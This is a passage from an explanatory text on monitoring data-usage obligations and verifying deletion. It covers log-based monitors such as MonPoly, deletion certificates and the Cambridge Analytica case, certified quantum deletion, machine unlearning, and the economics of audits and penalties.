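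The program turns each obligation into a timed automaton, a state diagram with clocks. Each signal moves the automaton along an arrow to its next state. If no arrow fits, the recipient has broken the obligation, and if the automaton reaches a final state, the recipient has fulfilled it. The researchers added counters for limits such as five plays, and direct support for rules such as "send this only to these two people". Without that support, such a rule would have to list everyone who may not receive the data, which would make the monitor very large and cause problems whenever a new person joined the system.

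In a 2007 test on a modest computer, the prototype tracked 1,000 obligations at once. Signals arrived every 150 milliseconds on average, and the monitor processed each one in under 100 milliseconds, so it could keep up.

The monitor's verdicts are only as reliable as the signals it receives. The researchers list three conditions: the signals must match what happens on the recipient's side, nobody may tamper with the signalling mechanism, and nobody may alter or block the signals on the way. They leave open how to guarantee any of these. If the connection is unreliable, they suggest moving the monitor to the recipient's machine, where it can go online from time to time to report any violations. This copes with a poor connection, but a dishonest recipient could then interfere with more of the checking.

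Several later studies used a monitor called MonPoly, which reads a log of timestamped events and lists every breach of a policy. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that the tool waits to judge whether a deadline was met until it has read every entry that could affect the verdict. One of their rules requires a manager to approve every published report within six days. If someone publishes a report on the 1st and nobody approves it, MonPoly can report the breach once it reads an entry dated after the 7th. If logging stopped on the 3rd with no approval recorded, MonPoly could not determine whether the deadline was met.

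### Logs with gaps

MonPoly assumes that an event missing from the log did not happen. Real logs often have gaps, and a monitor that ignores them may wrongly report someone for a violation. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) therefore allows each basic statement about the log to be true, false or unknown. A statement can be unknown because it concerns the future, because another department has not yet handed over its log, or because it needs human judgement.

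Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as the current log allows. It then outputs the rest as a residual policy and checks that against a later version of the log. They prove that each pass ends, that the residual policy gives the same result as the original on any extension of the log, and that it contains only statements whose truth could not be determined from the log.

One of their examples comes from HIPAA, the US law on health information. If a patient asks a hospital for their own records, someone in the records department must respond as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Suppose the log runs to day 20 and contains no reply. The algorithm gives no verdict, and the requirement to reply by day 30 stays in the residual policy. On day 25 the log records a message to the patient from a member of the records department. The algorithm can confirm the sender's role and the date, but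 a person has to judge whether the message contained the information the patient asked for and whether the hospital could feasibly have replied sooner.

Garg and colleagues applied the method to the 84 HIPAA clauses on transmitting health information. They estimated that a computer could settle every statement in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the statements in 24 others. Even the automatic checks depend on what people have recorded. For example, a computer can read a label marking a message as containing someone's medical history, but the sender attaches the label and may get it wrong.

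A monitor can treat a missing entry as a breach only if it can determine which of its logs are complete. Heartbeats and sequence numbers can show this for part of a log. If the sequence numbers have no gaps up to Tuesday evening's heartbeat, the monitor can check whether the logging program detected a deletion before then, but later events remain unknown.

### Monitors on real logs

Researchers have run MonPoly on logs from several working systems. These studies measure how well a monitor finds logged breaches, but they cannot show how many went unlogged.

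One study concerned a Nokia campaign that collected locations, calls and text messages from mobile phones, under policies about how the data could be used. According to *Monitoring the Internet Computer* (Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, 2023), the study covered three databases running on different parts of a distributed system. Each part observes only its own actions, which *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2013) describes as a major challenge. The researchers merged the logs into one, but events with the same timestamp could then end up in any order. If a log showed a use of data and a withdrawal of consent in the same second, for instance, nobody could tell from it which came first. The researchers therefore used only policies for which that order does not affect the verdict.

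In the Google study, computers uploaded about a terabyte of log data a day. Basin and colleagues extracted 26 billion relevant events from two years of it, about 100 times as many as in the Nokia log. They checked six policies, including the one about updates. Each policy concerned one computer at a time, so they could divide the log by computer into 10,000 slices and check them in parallel on 1,000 machines. Five of the policies took 2 to 2.5 hours each to check, and the other took almost 12.

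The slow policy limited remote login sessions to 24 hours, which amounts to a duty to log out in time. The log contained about 1.11 billion logins but 1.05 billion logouts. A missing logout could mean the session had stayed open or the computer had dropped off the network. The researchers assumed that losing the connection closes the session, so their formula required a logout only if the computer's "net" events continued throughout the day.

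They withheld the number of violations because the data were sensitive, but described two patterns. Some people accessed sensitive resources on a Monday before letting their computers update after the weekend. The monitoring also helped to establish that updates had not worked properly on certain types of computer during a particular period, which no single missed update would have shown.

Arfelt and colleagues published results from a much smaller log. The Dreyer Foundation in Denmark awards grants to projects in law and architecture, and its case management system had logged 12,151 events for 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. The log contained entries such as "Application received" and "Payout", while the researchers' formulas referred to actions such as giving consent, using data and deleting them, so they wrote a table that matched entries to actions. For example,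 it matched "Application received" to giving consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box before submitting the form.

MonPoly processed the translated log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

| Rule | Violations | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use data only with consent or on another legal ground | 8 | Seven applicants had supplied an account number before approval, and the foundation paid one applicant with no approval on record |
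| Delete data on request | 8 | Applicants had withdrawn their applications, but the foundation never deleted them |
| Do not use data after deleting them | 1 | Staff had recorded the last payment after marking the application as complete |

The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had not broken the law at the time. The researchers say some of the violations, such as recording a payment late, seem inconsequential, but they consider the lack of any process for deleting withdrawn applications a definite violation.

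The eight missing deletions are weaker evidence of the failures Agency A wants to detect than they appear to be, because the translation table treats an entry that marks an application as complete, or a notice of rejection, as the deletion of the data. MonPoly therefore checked whether each case had reached a step at which the foundation should have deleted the data. If staff had closed a case and kept the file, the translated log would still have shown a deletion. The log also lacked the entries needed to check some other duties, such as giving people access to their data.

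Arfelt and colleagues do not expect monitors to replace human auditors. A monitor can check that an organisation sent every message it owed, while auditors read a sample of the messages to see whether the contents comply with the law.

The 2023 study monitored the Internet Computer, a platform of more than 1,200 machines that run financial and other applications. Basin and colleagues wrote eight policies and tested them on 67 logs from system tests and three hours of logs from the live platform, which contained about 17 million entries. MonPoly handled nearly all the test logs. The team could check only four of the policies on the live logs, because the others needed detailed entries that the platform doesn't record in normal operation. MonPoly kept up with the live stream for two of those four policies but fell steadily behind for the other two.

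Much of the work went into the policies and the logging. The researchers dropped several policies because the developers considered logging the necessary events infeasible. When the monitor reported a violation, the researchers had to work out whether they had found a real fault, misunderstood the system or made a mistake in the formula. Developers also changed log messages without realising that a monitor depended on them, which broke the program that prepared the log for MonPoly.

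Missing entries also caused trouble in a policy that compared how often the machines in a group wrote to their logs, treating an unusual rate as an early sign of a fault. The obvious formula counts the entries from each machine, but it gives no count, rather than zero, for a machine that has written nothing. The researchers had to add a list of all the machines that should be active, so that one with no entries would appear with a zero. A provider that relies on reports needs a similar list of every recipient that owes one.

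Another policy required each group of machines to add a new block to its shared ledger within 80 seconds of the last one. The formula compares the times of two successive blocks, so it reports a late block only when that block arrives. If a group stopped adding blocks permanently, the formula would never report a violation. For that case, the platform relies on a separate alert that notifies the developers when the rate of new blocks drops too low.

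## Why deletion is hard to verify

The audit scheme for the 90-day rule works only if the auditor can tell whether Agency B has kept a copy of the record anywhere. The auditor can prove a breach by producing a copy, but a search that finds none shows only that there was no copy in the places searched.

The two findings differ in logical form. Let $L$ be the set of all places where B could keep data, including disks, memory sticks, email accounts and other organisations' computers. B has kept the record $d_1$ if at least one place holds it:

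$$\exists \ell \in L:\ \mathrm{holds}(\ell,d_1)$$

B has deleted the record if no place holds it:

$$\forall \ell \in L:\ \neg\,\mathrm{holds}(\ell,d_1)$$

An auditor can prove that B kept a copy by finding one, but to prove that B kept none, the auditor would have to check every place in $L$. A has no list of those places, and B may not have one either.

### Why a recipient cannot prove that it kept no copy

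Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, illustrate the problem with a locked safe. If A gives B a safe with a letter inside and keeps the key, B can show that it has given up the letter by returning the safe. If A gives B an encrypted file instead, B can return the file but keep a copy, then read it if B ever gets the key.

A recipient of ordinary digital data cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Suppose an honest B deletes A's record by running certain commands, and sends A all the resulting logs and signatures. A dishonest B could first copy the record to a memory stick, put the stick in a drawer, and later run the same commands and send the same evidence. Because the evidence is identical, any test that accepts the honest B also accepts the dishonest one.

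The argument assumes that B can copy the record without altering it and that B has storage A cannot inspect. If either assumption fails, B may be able to prove to A that it deleted the record.

### What a deletion certificate establishes

A deletion certificate is a signed statement that the signer has deleted certain data. A digital signature shows who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The certificate therefore identifies someone to hold responsible, but its truth depends on the signer's honesty and knowledge.

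Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the SCL group, obtained data on about 30 million US voters that an app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. Facebook learned of this from press coverage in 2015 and asked the company to delete the data and anything derived from them. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, a director of SCL Elections, certified to Facebook in a signed statement that the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage".

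The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later searched the company's premises under warrant. It reported its findings, drawn from emails and interviews, in a letter to a parliamentary committee (ICO, 2020). Staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 to find and delete the data. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and back-up files, so the first attempt had missed copies. Emails showed staff trying to work out whether they had deleted the data. The ICO found confusion among staff about how well the process had worked, so even an honest signer would have had trouble knowing whether the certificate was true.

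The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) had already concluded that the company failed to delete all the data promptly "despite assurances given that it had done so". Models built from the data may also have survived. Investigators found data that appeared to come from the company or its supplier in several Gmail accounts and on servers, along with evidence that the supplier had shared data with another company and two universities. It is less clear which copies SCL itself still held on the day Nix signed, since some of the data turned up with other people.

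The ICO reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, but still could not always tell whether the data it found had come from the app. It then required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held, so it was again relying on certificates.

A deletion certificate is more useful if the signer lists the systems searched, the method used and the places left out. An auditor can then check each entry, though the list covers only the places the signer thought of.

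### Where copies survive in ordinary systems

A recipient that wants to delete everything first has to decide what counts as deletion. Chakraborty, Elvy and colleagues, in *Data-CASE*, distinguish four meanings:

- **Reversibly inaccessible:** the person the data describe can no longer read them, but the organisation still can.
- **Deleted:** the organisation has physically erased the data and all copies.
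- **Strongly deleted:** it has also erased any derived data that identify the person.
- **Permanently deleted:** it has also cleaned the drive with advanced techniques.

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, supports the first three kinds of erasure through different combinations of commands, but not permanent deletion. Two organisations could therefore both truthfully certify that they had "erased" a record, even though one of them could still read it.

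*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) traces where Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, keeps copies of documents. The delete command marks a document as deleted, and the document stops appearing in searches, but its contents remain in several places.

| Place | Why Elasticsearch keeps a copy there | How long the copy lasts after the delete command |
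|---|---|---|
| Main data structures | Speed | Until the program next merges its files |
| Caches | Speed | Depends on how busy the system is |
| Transaction log | Recovery after a crash | Until the program next flushes the log |
| Snapshots | Full back-ups | No limit |
| Event logs | Monitoring | No limit |
| Replica on another server | Availability | As long as on the main server |

Elasticsearch's commands can delete a chosen item only from the main data structures, and even there they do not guarantee when the erasure will happen. Sun and colleagues wrote about 450 lines of code to delete items from the other places they are stored. On a collection of 36 million documents, the process took about 24 minutes, nearly all of it spent restoring a snapshot, deleting the data from it and making a new one. Clearing the caches also slowed the search engine to 50–60% of its normal speed for several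 seconds.

That is a modest effort for a thorough deletion, but the code covers only one program, and a large organisation may run hundreds. The code also does not prevent anyone from recovering the data from the physical disk.

### What regulators have found

Sun and colleagues also studied how regulators have enforced the GDPR's right to erasure. They found that 205 of the 4,206 enforcement decisions from the law's first five years cited this right. In 54 cases the organisation never answered the person's request, and in 25 it answered late. In 17 cases the organisation replied that it had erased the data when it had done nothing.

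These numbers are a poor measure of how often deletion fails inside organisations. About half the decisions cited problems in dealing with the person who made the request, and 37% cited mistakes in deciding whether to grant it. The researchers note that such failures are easier to catch than failures in data storage. People know when they get no reply, but those who get a false confirmation usually have no reason to complain, so the 17 false confirmations are only the ones that were discovered.

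In 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, ran a broader review of how organisations handle erasure requests. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies to a shared questionnaire. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and half of them raised concerns about back-ups, where many organisations had no specific procedure for erasure requests. Some organisations waited for a newer back-up to overwrite the old one, and many treated back-ups as outside the scope of a request without giving a reason. Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a law firm's summary, adds that some organisations could not stop deleted data from returning when they restored a back-up.

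The authorities also found that some organisations closed a person's online account but kept the data in their internal systems, believing they had complied. Others anonymised data instead of deleting them, but so weakly that the data still counted as personal.

The sample probably makes the organisations look better than they are. Most of the evidence is their own answers, and some authorities did not ask for supporting documents. Four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, and the EDPB lists fear of an investigation as one possible reason. Most of the organisations that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures were largely untested.

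The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and it praises software that automatically records each deletion. Such a record can show that a command ran on a particular system. It would help an organisation that forgets its back-ups if the back-ups are connected to the software.

### Proving that a device has overwritten its memory

The dishonest B in the memory stick example needs somewhere to hide its copy. A proof of secure erasure is a protocol in which a device shows a verifier that it has filled its whole memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old.

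*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents memory-erasure protocols for small, cheap devices that may contain malware. In the simplest one, the verifier sends the device a random sequence as long as its memory, and the device stores it. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen blocks, one per round, and checks that each answer is correct and arrives in time.

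If the device has saved old data in a fraction $f$ of its memory, it has had to discard that fraction of the sequence. Ignoring lucky guesses, its chance of passing $r$ rounds is about

$$(1-f)^r$$

A device that keeps old data in 10% of its memory passes 50 rounds about 0.5% of the time, while one that keeps it in 1% passes about 60% of the time. On a device with a megabyte of memory, 1% is roughly 10 kilobytes, enough for an encryption key or a short record, so detecting small remnants reliably takes many more rounds.

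The random sequence can be inconveniently long, so in another version the verifier sends only a short seed, from which the device calculates the values it must store. A device that has deleted some of them can recalculate them, but not quickly enough to answer on time.

The verifier has to know how much memory the device has and be sure which device it is testing, for example by looking at it. The device must also have no outside help, since a second device could store the sequence and supply the answers. Earlier protocols therefore required cutting the device off from all communication, by jamming or a metal enclosure. Bursuc and colleagues need only assume that any helper is far enough away for its answers to arrive late.

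None of this would settle Agency B's case, because B could have copied the record to another machine before the test began, and the test covers only one device's current memory. Bursuc and colleagues say their protocols are not data erasure tools, because the protocols do not try to prevent forensic recovery. They are meant for cleaning an infected device before installing new software, where a copy of the malware elsewhere does not matter.

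### Destroying the key instead of the data

If B stores only an encrypted version of the record and A holds the key, A can destroy the key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten copies in caches and back-ups. A company running Elasticsearch could encrypt each person's data with a separate key, then destroy one person's key instead of rebuilding its snapshots.

"No copy of the key remains" has the same logical form as "no copy of the record remains", but it is easier to establish. Keys are typically only 32 bytes long and can stay on a few machines that A runs. If A has never released the key, A does not need to rely on anything B says.

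Deleting the decryption key, like leasing it, stops working once B has read the record, because B can keep the key or a decrypted copy. It can also fail if A restores an old back-up of the key store, which brings the key back.

The encryption must also remain secure for as long as encrypted copies exist. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who has kept an encrypted copy may recover the data if the key leaks later or code-breaking advances. If B keeps an encrypted file for 20 years, the cipher has to withstand any advances in code-breaking during that time.

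A provider can also give keys an expiry date. For instance, a key service could create a new key each month, give it to authorised recipients on request, and destroy it when that month's data are due for deletion. The encrypted copies then become unreadable without anyone having to delete them, even if the recipient has gone out of business. Expiring keys protect against someone who steals an old back-up after the expiry date, but not against a recipient that has already read the data. The provider must also trust the key service to destroy each key on time. A provider can renew a lease after a mistake but cannot recover a destroyed key, so an error in the schedule can permanently destroy data that people still need.

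### Certified deletion of quantum data

Quantum physics makes it possible to send data that a recipient cannot copy. Broadbent and Islam were the first to formally define encryption with certified deletion, and they gave a scheme that satisfies the definition. The recipient gets an encrypted message encoded in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The recipient can then send back a string of ordinary bits as proof that it can no longer recover the message, even if it later gets the decryption key.

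Chung and colleagues describe a simple version that hides one secret bit. The provider prepares each qubit in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring a qubit in the basis the provider used gives the correct value, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random value and destroys the original. Qubits in one basis carry the message, and qubits in the other serve as checks. The recipient gets the list of which qubits are in which basis only in encrypted form.

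Suppose the provider sends six qubits.

| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, hidden from the recipient | Message | Check | Check | Message | Check | Message |
| Value the provider encoded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result if the recipient measures every qubit in the check basis | Random | 0 | 1 | Random | 1 | Random |
| Result if the recipient measures every qubit in the message basis | 1 | Random | Random | 1 | Random | 0 |

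The provider adds up the message qubits, 1 + 1 + 0, and gets an even total, so it sends the secret bit unchanged. If the total had been odd, it would have flipped the bit. The recipient has to know whether the total was odd or even to recover the secret.

To delete the secret, the recipient measures every qubit in the check basis and sends the provider all six results. The provider looks only at qubits 2, 3 and 5, and accepts the results if they are 0, 1 and 1. The recipient has now lost the values of the message qubits, so learning the list later does not help. If it had measured every qubit in the message basis instead, it would have had a one in eight chance of guessing all three check values correctly. With 100 check qubits, the chance would be one in $2^{100}$. The security proof also covers recipients that combine the two strategies.

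The list of qubit bases must stay hidden until the recipient has sent its measurement results. A recipient that knows the list can measure every qubit in the correct basis, which lets it read the secret and still pass the check. Broadbent and Islam's definition therefore reveals the key only after the recipient has produced the certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same problem in public-key encryption, where a dishonest receiver can read the secret and still produce a valid certificate.

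Certified deletion proves that a recipient gave up data it had not read. It suits a company that stores encrypted files for a customer. Agency B's statisticians have to read the record to do their work, and after that B can't use this method to prove deletion. Broadbent and Islam suggested combining certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and later researchers have built such schemes. With such a scheme, B could compute a statistic without seeing the record, but A would have to decrypt the result.

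The equipment for quantum certified deletion is also immature. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration, which used single photons. In the basic version, 0.96% of the measurements were wrong, well below the 11% at which the scheme stops working. But the experimenters had no quantum memory, so the recipient had to choose between reading and deleting as the photons arrived. Enforcing a 90-day deletion rule this way would require a memory that could store the photons' quantum states for 90 days.

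Chung and colleagues have reduced the number of qubits needed. Under the standard definition of security and without idealised assumptions, earlier schemes needed a number of qubits per bit of data proportional to the security parameter, a number such as 128 that sets how hard the scheme is to break. A one-megabyte file would have taken on the order of a billion qubits. For long enough files, the new schemes need only slightly more qubits than the file has bits, or roughly nine million for the same file.

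### Data already used to train a model

Deleting a record from a dataset does not change a model that someone has already trained on it. Cambridge Analytica's models, for example, could outlast the Facebook data used to build them. In a settlement with Nix and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, required them to delete both the personal data and any work product derived from that data. When a whole model is deleted, a verifier must still check for copies, as with any data, but does not have to determine what the model retained.

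An organisation that wants to delete particular records but keep its model has to remove their influence from the model, which researchers call machine unlearning. Sun and colleagues describe it as a young field with no general or efficient method. Most of the work they review tries to make deletion more efficient for particular kinds of model. Some organisations cannot even find the records. Clearview AI trained its facial recognition system on billions of images from the internet without tagging them by person, so it could not identify all the photographs of people who asked for erasure.

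The cleanest way to remove a record from a trained model is to train a new model without it. An auditor then has to establish what data went into the new model and whether the old one still exists, and both checks depend largely on the organisation's own documentation. Unlearning methods try to reach a similar result with less computation by adjusting the existing model. A check would compare the adjusted model with one trained without the record.

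An auditor can also test the model directly, by trying to get it to reproduce the record or by measuring whether it is more confident on that record than on similar records that were not in its training data. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, the unlearning has almost certainly failed. Failing to extract anything does not show that the unlearning worked, because other prompts might succeed and further training on related material may bring the information back.

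Models also make it harder to prove that data remain. If a language model gives a citizen's date of birth, it may have learned the date from A's record or from a newspaper. If B trained a model on 10,000 tax records, removing one might change its predictions too little for any test to show whether the model had unlearned that record. Tests are likely to work better on large groups of records than on a single person's data, although the right to erasure belongs to individuals.

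### Duties to delete and orders to preserve

Suppose on day 80 a court orders B to preserve all documents relevant to a lawsuit, including A's record. A's rule requires B to delete the record within the next ten days, and the order forbids B to delete it, so no trace satisfies both $F^{\leq 10}\,\mathrm{del}(d_1)$ and $G\,\neg\mathrm{del}(d_1)$.

The GDPR settles many such conflicts in favour of keeping the data. An organisation may refuse erasure if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. In one Danish case, gambling law required a betting company to keep betting records for five years. The company's mistake was failing to explain this to the person who asked for erasure. In 37 of the 205 decisions that Sun and colleagues studied, an organisation had mishandled the relationship between the right to erasure and other laws.

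Organisations can also keep too much data. The EDPB reports that one organisation applied its longest retention period to all its data, though that period was meant for only one activity. The EDPB recommends that organisations record the legal reason for each period. An organisation that has to keep data someone wants erased can still separate that data from the rest and restrict its use.

A could write the exception into its rule by requiring B to delete the record by day 90 or, if a court has ordered B to preserve it, within 30 days after the order ends. B could then invent an order, so A should ask to see it and check with the court. A also has to find out when the order ends, because B's new deadline depends on that date.

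Automatic deletion makes such exceptions more urgent. A monitor that deletes records inside B's system on day 90 would destroy evidence unless someone had configured it to account for the order. A key service that destroys keys on a schedule would do the same, and nobody could reverse the loss.

Investigators may need data that someone else should have deleted. The ICO used what remained of the Facebook data to work out how Cambridge Analytica had processed it. The ICO did not begin returning the seized material, or make sure that the data and models were destroyed, until its investigation was closing in 2020.

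Proving a deletion can also require keeping some data. If an organisation cannot safely edit its back-ups, the EDPB expects it to record erasure requests and apply them again after restoring a back-up. But in 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about such requests in its logs. A date and a case number may be enough to show an auditor that a deletion took place, but to repeat the deletion, the organisation also needs something that identifies the person's data, such as a customer number.

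## Penalties and compensation after a breach

If an audit finds that Agency B still has the record on day 91, A's policy can prescribe compensation, the general term for penalties, repairs and lowered trust ratings. Compensation can make up for some of the harm, and the prospect of it may persuade B to delete the record on time.

### What a policy can prescribe

*Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications* (Bettini, Jajodia and colleagues, 2002) uses a loan system as an example. Registered users may apply for a loan, and successful applicants get the money after promising to repay it on a schedule. The system monitors whether they keep that promise. If a user does not, it can lower the user's trust rating, replace the missed obligation with a costlier one, inform the authorities, or end the agreement. It can also reward users who keep their promises, for instance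 by raising a reliability rating that works like a credit score.

Bettini and colleagues compare obligations by giving each one a numerical weight, which is lower for those users would prefer. They expect a company to prefer notifying a software supplier of each new installation over buying separate copies. A supplier could therefore require notices at first, then separate purchases if the company misses a notice. The researchers point out that the system has to tell the user about such a change.

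Hilty and colleagues credit a 2003 paper from their group with the method of checking an observable obligation at its deadline and responding to a breach. The response can be a lower rating, legal action or reduced service.

The idea is older than usage control. In a 2002 discussion on an OASIS mailing list, a participant cited a 1985 paper by Naftaly Minsky and Abe Lockman on adding obligations to privileges, and suggested attaching a punishment to the access in case the user did not meet the obligation. XACML's decision point could then send the enforcement point instructions for responding to a failure, without having to predict whether the user would delete a record within 60 days.

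### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only because someone has broken another duty. Such duties caused problems in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963 with an example about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Let $h$ mean that he goes, $t$ that he tells them he is coming, and $O$ "it ought to be that".

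$$O(h) \qquad O(h \Rightarrow t) \qquad \neg h \Rightarrow O(\neg t) \qquad \neg h$$

Suppose a man ought to go to help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and he does not go. These four statements are intuitively consistent, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where $O(p)$ means that $p$ is true in every ideal world. Let $t$ mean that he tells them. He goes and tells them in every ideal world, so the first two statements imply $O(t)$. The last two imply $O(\neg t)$, so he both ought to tell them and ought not to.

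Usage control mostly avoids this problem because its rules refer to time. B's duty to delete the record covers days 0 to 90, and any duty to pay for a breach starts afterwards, so the two never conflict.

ODRL, the W3C's policy language, calls what follows a missed duty a "consequence" and what follows a forbidden act a "remedy". In one of its examples, a party that fails to delete a document must pay €10 to a charity and still delete the document. In another, a party may distribute a dataset if it credits the source. If it fails to give credit, it must accept tracking, which gives the provider a better view of its later conduct.

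An ODRL consequence is added to the original duty, so the recipient cannot pay a penalty instead of deleting the data. This causes a problem when the duty has a deadline, because a supplier who misses it and owes a $100 fine can pay the fine but can no longer deliver on time. W3C therefore recommends that software relax the original deadline once the consequence applies, so that the supplier can still meet the duty.

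In W3C's example of a remedy in ODRL, an organisation that indexes a dataset it was forbidden to index must anonymise the dataset, and the prohibition then counts as "not infringed". Under Hilty and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a breach is permanent. This difference matters for trust ratings because a provider using ODRL's approach could have no record that the recipient broke the rule, unless it kept a separate history.

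### Who carries out the penalty

In the audit scheme for the 90-day rule, A's goal was to penalise B if B had not deleted the record. "If not this, then that" is logically the same as "this or that", so the goal can also be written as

$$@_B[F^{\leq 90}\,\mathrm{del}(d_1)] \;\vee\; @_A[X^{90}F^{\leq 30}\,\mathrm{penalize}(B,\mathrm{pen})]$$

where $\vee$ means "or". A cannot make the left side true, but it can make the right side true by acting on its own. A duty on B that A cannot enforce has become a duty on A, which A can build into its own monitor.

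The formula would also be true if A penalised B after B had deleted the record. B would then have no reason to comply, so the policy also has to forbid penalties without a breach.

Hilty and colleagues treat A's monitor as a trusted system that always follows its rules. That is reasonable for a penalty that only changes an entry in A's own files, though other penalties depend on more people. In the agencies' policy, for example, B needs a high trust level to get the second record, $d_2$. If A's monitor lowers B's trust level after a breach, it will refuse B's next request for $d_2$ without anyone at A having to decide.

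| Response to the breach | Who has to act | When it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower B's trust rating | A | B wants nothing more from A, and no other provider uses the rating |
| Reduce or end B's service | A | B already has what it needs |
| Impose a costlier duty | B | B ignores that duty too |
| Demand a payment | B, or a court that seizes the money | B has no money |
| Inform the authorities | A, then the authorities | The authorities have more urgent cases |
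| Keep a deposit | Whoever holds the money | The deposit is smaller than B's gain |

A demand for payment creates another duty with a deadline, which B can break by doing nothing. An ODRL policy cannot set a further penalty for that breach, because W3C forbids a consequence from having a consequence of its own. Someone outside the policy then has to act, usually a court, which can take the money without B's cooperation.

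A may also have reasons not to penalise B. B may be a valuable customer, or a lawsuit might cost €30,000 and recover €20,000. If B can foresee that A will not act, the threat of a penalty will not influence B. A can make the threat more believable by automating the penalty, or by giving the right to claim it to someone who would want to, such as the citizen whose record B kept.

Software can at least report a missed duty. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a prototype that registers each duty with its deadline and sends an alert if nobody has discharged it in time. They built it partly because they judged that ODRL defines duties without any model for enforcing them. Whoever receives the alert still has to decide what to do.

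### How large a penalty has to be

A recipient that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to lose. In *Evidence-based compliance engineering*, Hulstijn says managers typically make this comparison. Unless they have a moral reason to comply, they spend money on compliance only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the expected loss from sanctions and damage to the organisation's reputation, is larger than the saving. Hulstijn does not test this description, and plenty of recipients comply out of habit or concern for the people involved. But a provider can use it to check whether a threat could work on a recipient that has no such motives.

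Let $a$ be the probability that A audits B, $d$ the probability that an audit detects the breach, $P$ the penalty and $G$ what B gains by keeping the record. The threat deters B if

$$a \times d \times P > G$$

Suppose B would gain €10,000 from a breach, A audits 5% of recipients, and an audit detects 80% of breaches. B's chance of getting caught is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, so for the expected penalty to exceed €10,000, the penalty has to be more than €250,000, which is 25 times the gain.

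The penalty's effect depends on B's own estimate of these numbers. If B believes that A audits only 1% of recipients, the penalty has to exceed €1.25 million to deter B. A can correct such a belief for free by publishing how many audits it does.

The penalty also has to grow with the size of the breach. Suppose B holds ten such records and the penalty is a flat €250,000. Keeping one record is no longer worthwhile, but keeping all ten brings in €100,000 for the same expected loss of €10,000. A penalty for each record removes the incentive to keep all ten.

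A provider could save money by auditing very rarely and setting an enormous penalty, but audits sometimes accuse innocent recipients. If 2% of audits of compliant recipients wrongly report a breach, B can be penalised even if it complies, so the penalty in the example has to rise to about €256,000. With 200 compliant recipients and ten audits per round, one innocent recipient would face that penalty about once every five rounds. Frequent audits with modest penalties cost more, but each false accusation does less damage.

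Penalties are often modest in practice. For *GDPRxiv*, Sun, Jacobs and colleagues collected more than 8,000 official GDPR documents, including enforcement decisions from the law's first four years. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, yet 80% of the fines were below €10,000 and only 1.8% of violators had to pay millions. Regulators in Luxembourg, Ireland and France imposed 83% of the total amount. At the 4% chance of detection in the example, a €10,000 fine would deter only breaches worth less than €400. These figures don't show that fines are too low in general, since many of the violators may have been small or careless, and regulators can order changes as well as fines. But a provider should not assume that a recipient expects to pay the legal maximum.

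### Choosing how often to audit

If A cannot raise the penalty, it can work out the audit rate it needs instead:

$$a > \frac{G}{d \times P}$$

If a breach gains a recipient €10,000, audits detect 80% of breaches and the penalty is €100,000, A has to audit more than 12.5% of recipients to deter a breach. With 200 recipients, that means about 25 audits, which would cost €50,000 at €2,000 each, compared with €20,000 for auditing 5%. If every audit detected every breach, auditing 10% would be enough.

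A can do fewer audits if it knows which recipients would gain most from a breach. Suppose half of the 200 recipients would gain €2,000 and the other half €20,000. Auditing everyone at 25%, the rate needed for the second group, takes 50 audits. Auditing 2.5% of the first group and 25% of the second takes about 28. To do this, A needs some idea of what the data are worth to each recipient, and recipients have a reason to understate that value.

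Successful audits also create a problem. Once every recipient complies, the auditors find nothing, and A's managers may ask why they are spending €50,000 a year. If A stops the audits, recipients who notice will start to keep records again. Game theorists call this an "inspection game". When neither side can commit itself in advance, usually some recipients cheat and the inspector checks just often enough to make cheating barely worthwhile. A does better if it can commit to a fixed audit rate, for example by paying an outside auditor for the whole year and letting the auditor choose the cases at random.

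### Recipients that cannot pay

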